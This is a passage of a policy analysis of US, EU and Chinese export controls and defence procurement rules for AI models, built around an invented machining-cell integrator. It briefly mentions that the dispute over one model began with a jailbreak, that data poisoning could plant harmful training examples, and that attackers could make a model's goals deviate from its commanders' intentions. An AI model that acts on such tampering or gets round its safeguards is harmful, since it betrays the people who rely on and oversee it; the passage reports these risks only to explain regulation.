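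Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that weights freely available to the public were exempt. This matched the general treatment of published information under the EAR. It also reflected a practical limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The integrator's open-weight model would have been exempt for two separate reasons. Anyone could download it, and its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

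The rule took effect on publication, but exporters had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) reported that BIS began to rescind the rule two days before that deadline and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The formal notice came 18 months later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in which the agency confirms that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that the new rule removed on 19 November 2026, so the entry was in the regulations for 22 months.

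The November rule is about computing power. Among other things, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a factory needs to run a chat interface. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

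Models could also return to the list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS might use a holding category, ECCN 0Y521, once it has identified which technical features of a model concern it. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

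### The licence requirement for Anthropic's models

The US government can restrict a particular model even without an entry for weights. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified export and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. This letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them.

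Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. On 26 June, the department exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that exporting them no longer required a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

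The legal dispute was over whether using a model on someone else's server is an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had for years held that it is not, provided the foreign user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against the June letter in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a prompt sees the model's answer but not its weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

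The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct human-readable source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export under the EAR.

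Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position more plausible, at least in part. He distinguishes controlling the weights, which fit the law most clearly, from controlling dangerous outputs and controlling all access. An answer that explains how to build a controlled item could be "technology", whatever the status of the model that produced it. But this theory supports controlling particular answers much better than it supports a worldwide ban on access. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

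In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The letter's withdrawal a week later may leave the court little to decide. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many of its members doubted BIS had the power to control it.

Until then, export controls on AI had applied almost entirely to chips, and Rozenshtein calls this the first time the government had enforced them to control access to a model. Because the letter imposed a new requirement rather than punishing an illegal export, it gives little guidance on how prosecutors would treat a shop that sent a fine-tuned model abroad. In a factory, a machine that relied on paid access to Fable would have lost its chat interface that evening, whether it was in Ohio or Saxony, while a cell running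 an open-weight model on its own computer would have kept working.

### Selling a cell with a model inside

Suppose the integrator in Ohio starts selling complete machining cells that include the interface, and a company in Brazil orders one. The integrator has to classify the lathe, the computer, the software and any technical information that goes with them.

US and European lists have long controlled machine tools by accuracy. One entry covers lathes whose axes return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres over a travel of less than a metre. Most production lathes are less accurate than that, but some uses and destinations have looser thresholds that cover less accurate machines. The original open weights are published, so they are outside the EAR. The integrator's fine-tuned version is not published, but in the absence of a list entry it could probably be exported to Brazil without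 a licence if it contained no controlled information and the buyer was not under sanctions.

The computer in a product could be harder to export than the model it runs. Since November 2026, exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand has required a licence, unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An ordinary industrial computer can run a model with 8 billion parameters, but an integrator that installed a data-centre chip to run a larger model might need a licence for the chip and not for the weights.

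All of this is fairly well settled unless the Brazilian company makes shells. Under the ITAR, a US firm that helps foreigners manufacture a defence article may be providing a "defence service", which requires State Department approval. Tuning the interface for a shell-machining line could well qualify, even if the integrator used no controlled drawings.

### A foreign engineer working on the weights

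Suppose the integrator, still in Ohio, employs an Indian engineer on a work visa to improve the fine-tuned model. If the engineer opens the shell notes to prepare the training data, the integrator has released technical data to a foreign person, which requires prior approval. This rule is settled, and it applies even when the notes are used to train an AI system.

If a colleague prepares the data and the engineer handles only the finished weights, the answer is much less certain. Both Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay treat weights as technology, so giving them to a foreign employee could be a deemed export. This would rarely require a licence if the weights contain no controlled information, because no list entry applies. If they were trained on shell data, the need for a licence depends on whether the engineer learns anything about the shell. The engineer would learn nothing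 by looking at the file of 8 billion numbers, but might ask the model during testing how to machine the shell body and get the correct wall thickness, which looks like a release of technical data.

Permanent residents and refugees are not foreign persons under these rules, and US law protects them from discrimination in hiring, so the integrator cannot avoid the problem by refusing to hire anyone born abroad. It could more easily give the engineer a version of the model trained only on the pump housings.

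### Controlled drawings typed into a hosted model

A worker in the Ohio shop wants help with a difficult cut and pastes part of the shell drawing into a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers. If the servers are abroad, the shop has probably exported technical data, even if the connection to the website is encrypted. Both regimes exempt unclassified data that the sender protects with end-to-end encryption, under conditions that include where the recipient stores it. The exemption requires that no third party be able to decrypt the data, but a language model's host normally has to decrypt a drawing before the model can process it.

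If the servers are in the United States and only US persons can read what is on them, no export takes place. More commonly, the servers are in the United States but the host employs engineers and support staff of many nationalities. The State Department, like BIS, has said that actual access is a release but potential access is not. So the legal position depends on whether a foreign employee ever opened the conversation, perhaps to investigate a fault or check for misuse, and the shop has no way to find out. Some hosts sell separate services for government contractors, with US staff and US servers. These largely solve the problem for firms that know they need them.

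Training adds a further risk because developers often use customers' data to improve their next model, as Cen and colleagues noted. Many business contracts exclude this, but the terms of free accounts may allow it. If the drawing became part of a later model's training data, and that model repeated it to a user in another country, the shop's use of the model would have led to a disclosure that the shop could not see or reverse. It is unsettled whether the shop, the developer or both would then be the exporter.

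### Whether the fine-tuned weights are technical data

The hardest case is the integrator's own model after fine-tuning on the shell notes. One view is that the weights are another form of the notes. The legal definitions cover information in any form, and researchers have recovered verbatim passages of training text from language models by prompting them. If prompting the model produces the shell's dimensions, it is hard to see why the model file should be less controlled than a file containing the drawing. The ITAR strengthen this view because controlled material stays controlled when it becomes part of something larger. On this view, the Brazilian sale would need State Department approval even if the customer only made pumps.

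On the other view, training is more like an apprentice's experience. Training on ten million tokens of manuals, alarm records and notes slightly adjusts the model's 8 billion weights, and most individual facts may leave no recoverable trace. A regulator that treated all such weights as technical data would place the whole model under arms export controls because of a few pages that the model may not be able to reproduce.

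The definition of technical data supports a position in between. It covers information required to make or use a defence article, so the status of a model's weights should depend on whether someone could extract such information from them. An integrator could test this by asking the model for the shell's dimensions, materials and machining steps in many different ways. A correct answer would be a good reason to treat the weights as technical data. A hundred failures would be weaker evidence that they are not, since a more skilful questioner might succeed. Neither regime's definitions specify how many failures are enough.

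The integrator can largely avoid this open legal question by keeping the shell notes out of the training data and in a separate, access-controlled database, which the model searches only when an authorised worker asks. The shop can then lock the notes, delete them or leave them out when it sells a copy of the model. This is less convenient, and the search tool may fetch the wrong note, but the integrator then mainly has to settle the ordinary question of who may open a file.

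### European and Chinese rules

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) also combines a list of goods with controls on software and technology, and exempts technology in the public domain. The 2025 update of the list added advanced chips and quantum computers but no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. National authorities can require a licence for an unlisted product if they learn that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo.

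The rules differ for the shop in Saxony mainly because the EU has no general deemed-export rule. An Indian engineer can work on dual-use technology there without an export taking place, although some technical assistance to foreign visitors needs a licence. Emailing the same technology to India, or making it available for download there, is an export. Shell drawings fall under national laws on military goods, and sending them from Saxony even to Austria normally requires a transfer licence. If the drawings came from the United States, the ITAR still apply to them in Germany.

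China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use and military items and related technical data. Like the US rules, it applies to transfers to foreign people and organisations as well as to shipments across the border. A separate catalogue restricts the export of listed technologies, and in 2020 the government added interactive AI interfaces to it, including speech recognition. A Chinese company that sold the know-how behind a voice-controlled lathe might therefore need a licence. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and no export rule prevents a shop in Ohio from downloading one. A US ban on certain foreign AI in defence contracts might still prevent the shop from using the model for the shell bodies.

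### Export licensing as safety oversight

Export licensing does not serve as safety oversight in most cases, even though the dispute over Fable began with a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Cremean (2026) describes the task of AI policymakers as balancing innovation, technological advantage and security, with export controls central to it. An official reviewing the sale to Brazil would ask who the buyer was, what it made and how accurate the lathe was, but not whether the interface could set the clamping pressure too low. The official could therefore license a cell with a broken door interlock or refuse a safe one because of its buyer.

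Licensing can give a government leverage and information that it would otherwise lack. A licence can limit who may use the machine or grant a right to inspect the site, and exporters generally have to keep records, including the end user's name, for five years. Where a developer or machine builder cannot see past its direct customers, this would extend accountability to the factory using the machine. But this applies only to exports that need a licence, and most machines with an ordinary open-weight model inside do not need one.

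Anthropic's case shows how much this leverage can achieve. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company committed to work with the government on protocols and standards, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Commerce Department's own AI laboratory tested Fable's new safety filter. This was real technical scrutiny, and it probably would not have happened so quickly without the threat of a continued ban. However, it covered whether people could misuse the model to find and exploit software flaws, not whether the model would make mistakes in ordinary use, which is the main danger at the machining cell.

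The process also lacked much of what a manufacturer would expect from a safety assessment. No developer could have prepared for the June letter the way a machine builder can prepare for an assessor's visit by reading IEC 61508. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, and what criteria the department would use to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told a House committee that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

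Export controls can hinder safety work. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problems that worried the government. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from those weapons. Something similar could happen on a small scale in Ohio if the integrator hired a German functional-safety consultant to test every pressure the model can set. The consultant could start on the pump housings straight away but would need US government approval before seeing the shell drawings. A shop in a hurry might test only the housings and assume that the limits also suited the shells.

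## What defence procurement rules require of contractors that use models

A defence ministry can demand more of its suppliers than the general law does because, as the customer, it can write its demands into the contract. It could, for example, require every firm in the chain to test a model before letting it change a machine's settings. In the United States, the Pentagon and Congress have concentrated on the models that the military itself uses and on protecting defence information. The rules that apply to a small shop making shell bodies mostly concern secrecy, the origin of its software and the dimensions of its parts. The shop's workers depend mainly on ordinary workplace law for protection.

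### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave several orders that affect suppliers:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for buying models.
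- Officials must remove "blockers", which include testing, certification and security approvals. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, every contract for AI services was to permit "any lawful use".
- Programme managers must insist on documented, modular interfaces, so that another company can connect its own components without the prime contractor's help.

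Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model falls behind, and many of the existing rules were designed for older information technology. He accepts that haste carries risks, but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want.

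Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) object in *The NDAA* that the memo seems to put speed above everything else, while Congress has told the Pentagon to weigh the consequences of delay against the security risks.

The 30-day rule suits some uses much better than others. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a report benefits from a better model and can check the summary. The Pentagon might also buy a model to detect cracks in photographs of shell bodies. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one cracked body in 1,000, testers must run it on about 3,000 photographs of cracked bodies without a miss, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. They can then reuse the photographs to test each new version in an afternoon. A model that moves a machine takes much longer to retest because someone has to run the machine, and the next version may arrive before the test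 is finished.

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the federal law that requires realistic operational tests before a major weapon enters full production, nor can it suspend workplace safety law in a contractor's plant. But many military testing requirements come from directives and manuals, which it could waive. Hegseth wants to replace lengthy testing with continuous experiments in the field, with feedback within days. These experiments should reveal common faults sooner, but they are a poor way to find a fault that injures someone once in 10,000 uses.

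Modular interfaces, if well documented, would give an integrator information that it often lacks. But Hegseth's order makes it easier to add a model without consulting the prime contractor, which may be the only firm that understands the whole system.

#### "Any lawful use"

Some developers' usage policies restrict military use of their models. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants models without policies that could limit lawful military applications. There is a reasonable case for this, since a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw permission during an operation, and elected governments already decide what their armed forces may do.

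Some usage restrictions are also warnings about reliability, and Meta's rule against using Llama 3.1 to operate heavy machinery may be one of them. An "any lawful use" term would remove such restrictions without making the model more reliable. A developer could still disclose that its model is unreliable for a particular task, but it could no longer forbid that use. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects tension with commercial safety guardrails and suggests that some companies may need separate military and civilian products.

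OpenAI accepted the standard and announced that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts*. Anthropic rejected the standard, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Lawyers writing on LexBlog about the January memo noted that the Pentagon had not yet released its contract wording.

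Civilian agencies have been more cautious. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, proposed its own AI clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An early draft licensed the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". By June the GSA had retreated from that, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

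### Four sections of the fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost every year. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's memo. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the act's requirements because they are statutory. Four sections matter most for contractors.

| Section | What Congress required | Position in December 2026 | Subcontractors |
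|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI security policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Both deadlines have passed, and the Pentagon need not publish either document | No contract clause |
| 1513 | AI security framework and contract rules, with a progress update by 16 June 2026 | The framework and the rules have no deadline | Not mentioned |
| 1532 | Ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer by 17 January 2026 | In force | Not mentioned |
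| 1533 | Model assessment team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | Only the team is due so far | Outside its scope |

#### Security policy and contract rules

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security. The policy governs the Pentagon's own systems. It must address threats such as tampering, data leaks and jailbreaks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. A report due in August also had to assess the risks from unauthorised AI software in the department, including models from foreign countries of concern. Because the results go to congressional committees, a contractor may have no way to tell whether the Pentagon has finished the work.

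Section 1513 comes closer to a rule for contractors. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary to develop a security framework and then amend the Pentagon's procurement regulations, or "take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, theft, tampering and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and must give them protection similar to that of national security systems.

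In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro compares the new framework to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking whether contractors protect sensitive information. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programmes such as CMMC, but Phase 2 of CMMC, which was to make outside assessments much more common from November 2026, is on hold. *Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 2* (2026), a July change to the procurement rules, gives contracting officers instructions for the suspension.

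The defence contract rule had probably not appeared by late summer. After comments on GSA's civilian proposal closed on 3 August, the National Law Review still said that proposal would be the first stand-alone AI safeguarding clause in federal procurement.

Even a finished rule would apply only to firms that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the Pentagon acquires. A machine shop that sells shell bodies to an arms manufacturer would not be covered, because it has no such agreement and does not supply AI. A model developer that sells through another company might not be covered either.

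Section 1513 is also about security, which overlaps only partly with safety. A model can be well protected against theft and still misunderstand a phrase such as "the usual pressure for the thin ones". The overlap is largest when an attacker changes how a model behaves. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) warns that malicious actors could make a model's goals deviate from what its commanders intended.

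#### The ban on certain foreign models

Section 1532 already forbids contractors to use AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek "with respect to the performance" of a Pentagon contract (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*). The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from firms linked to High Flyer. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical functions.

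Congress told the Secretary to consider excluding AI from other companies that are based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that appear on certain US government lists. The ban extends to a company's AI only if the Secretary issues such guidance against it, and contractors must then stop using it. The statute is narrower than the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which describes the ban as though it already covered systems from all four countries. A contractor using one of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, would break this ban only if the Secretary had issued guidance against Alibaba's AI.

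The statute covers "successor" AI but does not define the term. The ban clearly covers an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek published after training Meta's Llama further on answers from a larger DeepSeek model. If an unrelated account fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and posts it under a new name, most of the weights are still DeepSeek's work, so it is safer to assume the ban applies. An integrator might not know where the weights came from.

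The ban applies regardless of how well a model works, and replacing a model can create a new hazard. If the integrator swaps a banned model for an American one, it needs to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests on the lathe. Section 1532 sets a date for ending use of the banned model but doesn't require anyone to test its replacement.

#### The model assessment team

Section 1533 is the most relevant of the four to safety in the ordinary sense. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must develop a standard way to assess the models the department uses. This includes performance standards, documentation, test procedures and a level of scrutiny that depends on the risk of each use. McDermid and colleagues similarly argue that an acceptable failure rate depends on what a model is connected to.

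Only "major" systems must be assessed, and to qualify a system needs at least 500 users in the department a year, among other conditions. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. They also doubt that the timetable can keep up, since developers will release many new models before the first assessments are due in 2028. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its procurement processes so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. It is unclear how this deadline fits with the assessment timetable, because a buyer may have to choose a model before the assessment team has decided how to assess it.

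#### The fiscal 2027 act

The next defence act could add to these duties. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

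A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The programme would gather evidence that nobody now collects systematically. It would help with factory accidents only if contractors had to report to it, but Basumallik and colleagues describe the proposed reporting as internal to the Pentagon.

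### Flow-down clauses in practice

Only some procurement rules come with a flow-down clause, though a prime contractor can add terms of its own.

Congress earlier barred federal contractors from supplying Huawei and ZTE equipment to the government or using it themselves. The standard contract clause required them to pass the supply ban on to subcontractors, but not the ban on use. A rule for section 1532 could follow the same pattern, which would leave a subcontractor free to run DeepSeek on its own machines. Cautious prime contractors will probably ban it in their orders anyway.

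Clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's procurement regulations is the one most likely to affect a machine shop's choice of model. Contractors must pass it on to any subcontractor that handles certain sensitive defence information, such as export-controlled drawings. The shop must then follow a NIST standard, which has 110 security requirements in the version commonly used, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. If it puts the drawings into a cloud service, the service must meet security requirements equivalent to the government's FedRAMP Moderate level, which a consumer chatbot is unlikely to do. Running the model on the shop's own computer avoids the cloud requirement, but the shop must still control who can use that computer.

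CMMC has looser requirements for industrial control equipment than for office computers, because firms often cannot update or lock down an old machine without breaking it. At Level 2, the level for most sensitive information, a firm has to list such equipment and explain how it manages the risks, but an assessor does not check the equipment against all 110 requirements. A PLC would normally count as industrial control equipment, but it is less clear whether a computer that runs a language model and stores shell drawings would.

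Defence contracts also include a safety clause for ammunition and explosives. Firms that handle these materials must follow a Pentagon safety manual, report serious accidents, and pass the same duties on to subcontractors whose work involves explosives. The clause does not cover inert parts, so it applies to a plant that fills shells but not to a shop that machines the empty steel bodies.

Quality clauses reach further down the supply chain. Contracts for critical or complex parts often require a quality system such as ISO 9001, and the prime contractor must pass the relevant requirements on to suppliers whose work needs that degree of control. ISO 9001 requires a firm to review and control changes in production so that its products still meet their specifications. Adding an interface that can alter clamping pressure is such a change, whether or not the interface is called AI. The review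 is meant to protect the part, but testing the clamp for that purpose would also reveal some of the dangers to the worker.

GSA's civilian draft takes a different approach. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* explains that the draft covers AI suppliers that have no contract with the government and makes the main contractor responsible for their compliance. This gives the government one firm to hold accountable, but that firm may have little power over a large developer. GSA's terms also mainly concern data, disclosure and usage rights.

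The Pentagon can also write to contractors directly. In July 2026 an Air Force laboratory told its contractors to find, report and remove one supplier's models, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### Weapons and the factories that make them

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do so without approving each shot. Basumallik and colleagues give the example of someone who assesses the situation and deploys a weapon that then operates autonomously.

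Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before use in operations. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days. NSPM-11 ordered the directive to be updated by early September 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions, given the disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

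Whichever definition the Pentagon adopts, manufacturing equipment such as a lathe is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover a model that schedules production, inspects parts or sets a clamp, even if every part ends up in a missile. The boundary is less clear for software. If a model writes code for a weapon's guidance system, that code becomes part of the weapon, and testers should examine it as such. The Pentagon also has new procedures for AI-assisted software development, which have been in force since 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

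| Use of a model | Directive 3000.09? | Assessment under section 1533? | Other likely controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting targets on an autonomous drone | Yes | If it counts as a major system | Weapon testing and legal review |
| Planning deliveries of spare parts for the Army | No | If it counts as a major system | Terms for AI services, including "any lawful use" |
| Inspecting shells at an arms manufacturer | No | No, if only the manufacturer uses it | Quality and inspection terms |
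| Setting clamping pressure at a subcontractor | No | No | Quality, information security and workplace law |

AI in military logistics is largely used by the Pentagon itself. Congress encouraged this use in section 347 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which concerns commercial AI in logistics. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group ARI, praises the section. A bad AI recommendation could send the wrong spare part to an aircraft unit, but maintenance staff would have a chance to notice before fitting it.

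Inspection deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because if a model passes a cracked shell, later checks may not catch the mistake before the shell reaches a gun. Army ammunition contracts often require the government to approve the equipment that inspects critical features, and an inspector could use that power to demand test results for the model. This control is older and more specific than anything in the AI strategy, but it works only if the manufacturer presents the model as part of the inspection equipment and seeks approval again when the model changes.

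### Audits and a smaller testing office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the Pentagon was still having difficulty counting its AI projects. An initial inventory listed 685, excluding classified projects. In June 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon was buying AI without department-wide guidance on how to do so. For that report, GAO interviewed 13 private companies about how they buy AI. It made four recommendations, one each for the department as a whole, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

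Section 1533 partly addresses that criticism by requiring guidelines for future models. GAO's audits covered AI that the Pentagon develops or buys, so their figures are weak evidence about models in contractors' factories. If the department had trouble listing its own AI projects, it is unlikely to know what software runs the machines of suppliers three tiers down the supply chain.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. It issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

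Halving the central office's staff does not halve the amount of testing, because the armed services' own test organisations do most of the hands-on work. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. The central office provides a second opinion, and it now has half as many people to do so while the Pentagon tries to adopt new models every few weeks. Congress did protect one kind of expertise in section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act, which requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

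The office evaluates what troops receive, so it would not have tested the machining cell even at its former size. Inspecting a shell that meets its specification would not reveal that the lathe nearly injured someone.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This internal rulebook covers AI throughout its life, in office software as well as weapons, and requires teams to assess ethical and safety risks. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers.

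JSP 936 differs from the January strategy mostly in emphasis. Hegseth's default is to deploy unless someone has a strong reason to stop, while a British team has to build a case for the system's dependability throughout the project. JSP 936 may therefore slow useful projects, and the ministry can relax the rules because it writes them itself. Its broader coverage is still an advantage, because it requires scrutiny of logistics models as well as weapons.

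JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, and suppliers have to follow it only if a contract requires them to. It would probably not apply to a British shop machining shell bodies, because the ministry would be buying steel parts, not AI. But British defence contracts have a cyber security condition, DEFCON 658, that suppliers must pass down the chain. As in the United States, security requirements extend further down the supply chain than safety assurance requirements for AI.

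The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators explained that national security is a matter for member states and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. This reasoning makes sense for a targeting system but is weaker for an interface on a lathe, because the danger to the worker is the same whatever the lathe makes.

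The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use suppliers. If an integrator sells the same interface to makers of pumps and makers of shells, the AI Act still applies to it. A company that adapts a military system for civilian use must also comply. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so a developer that offers a general-purpose model on the ordinary market still has its own duties even if one customer is an arms manufacturer.

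A company could try to avoid the Act by building a separate version for military customers. However, software for making shells may not have an exclusively military purpose in the Act's sense, since the legislators were mainly thinking of the armed forces' activities. For most small integrators, a second version would cost more than it saved, particularly when the interface is unlikely to be high-risk.

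### The shell-body order

If the arms manufacturer orders 10,000 shell bodies from the shop in Ohio, the Pentagon is not buying an AI service, so neither Hegseth's 30-day rule nor "any lawful use" applies to the model at the machining cell. The shop can leave its open-weight model unchanged for the whole order, which is safer than replacing it every month.

The order probably contains the information-security clause, since the shop needs the shell drawings. The shop must protect the computer beside the cell and the machining notes on it. An assessor might ask who can log in and whether the computer connects to the internet. Those questions help keep intruders away from the clamp, but they do not help catch the model's mistakes.

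The shop should also find out where its model came from. If it is a DeepSeek model, section 1532 would bar the arms manufacturer from using it for this work. The statute is less clear about the shop, which has no contract with the Pentagon, but the manufacturer is likely to insist that the shop remove it. Using a single permitted model for all work would be better than keeping the DeepSeek model for pump housings and disabling it for shell bodies, because having two ways of operating the same lathe can lead to mistakes.

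The quality terms come closest to addressing the hazard. When the shop adds the interface, it should review the change and perhaps machine and measure a new sample part. A sensible reviewer would test the highest and lowest pressures the model can set. If the review covers only the pressures the shop normally uses for shells, the sample will be perfect, but the model will still be able to set a dangerously low pressure.

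The result would be similar in Saxony. Defence orders there often include NATO quality requirements (AQAPs), which build on ISO 9001. Suppliers have to pass the relevant requirements down to their subcontractors. A government quality representative may be able to visit the shop. The representative would mainly check whether the shells meet the contract, but a good one could also ask how the clamp gets its settings.

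The arms manufacturer could close much of this gap in either country by adding one term to its order. The term would require the shop to report any software that can change a machining setting. It would also require the test of every setting, which the shop could otherwise choose whether to agree with its integrator. The manufacturer already has a commercial reason to ask for this, because a loose clamp spoils parts as well as endangering people. But the test would cost money, and if the manufacturer refused to pay for it, the shop might turn down its orders and make only pump housings.

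## Maps of the supply chain and what they leave out

Liability claims, export licences and bans on particular models all depend on knowing which model a product contains and who supplied it. Researchers have tried to work this out from news reports, model repositories and developers' published documentation. The resulting maps cover large developers in detail but show almost nothing about the small firms that connect models to machines, so the invented machining cell would not appear on any of them.

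### How Cen and colleagues built their map

Cen and colleagues built their map, published in November 2026, entirely from public web pages. An automated program builds and updates it:

1. It starts with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.
2. It searches Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", one month at a time from November 2022. There are two sets of keywords. The program uses each set in one general search and in separate searches of three news sites, which makes eight searches per provider per month.
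3. It downloads the pages it finds, except those behind paywalls, logins or blocks on automated visitors.
4. A language model reads each page twice and lists the relationships it describes between named organisations, with a supporting quotation for each.
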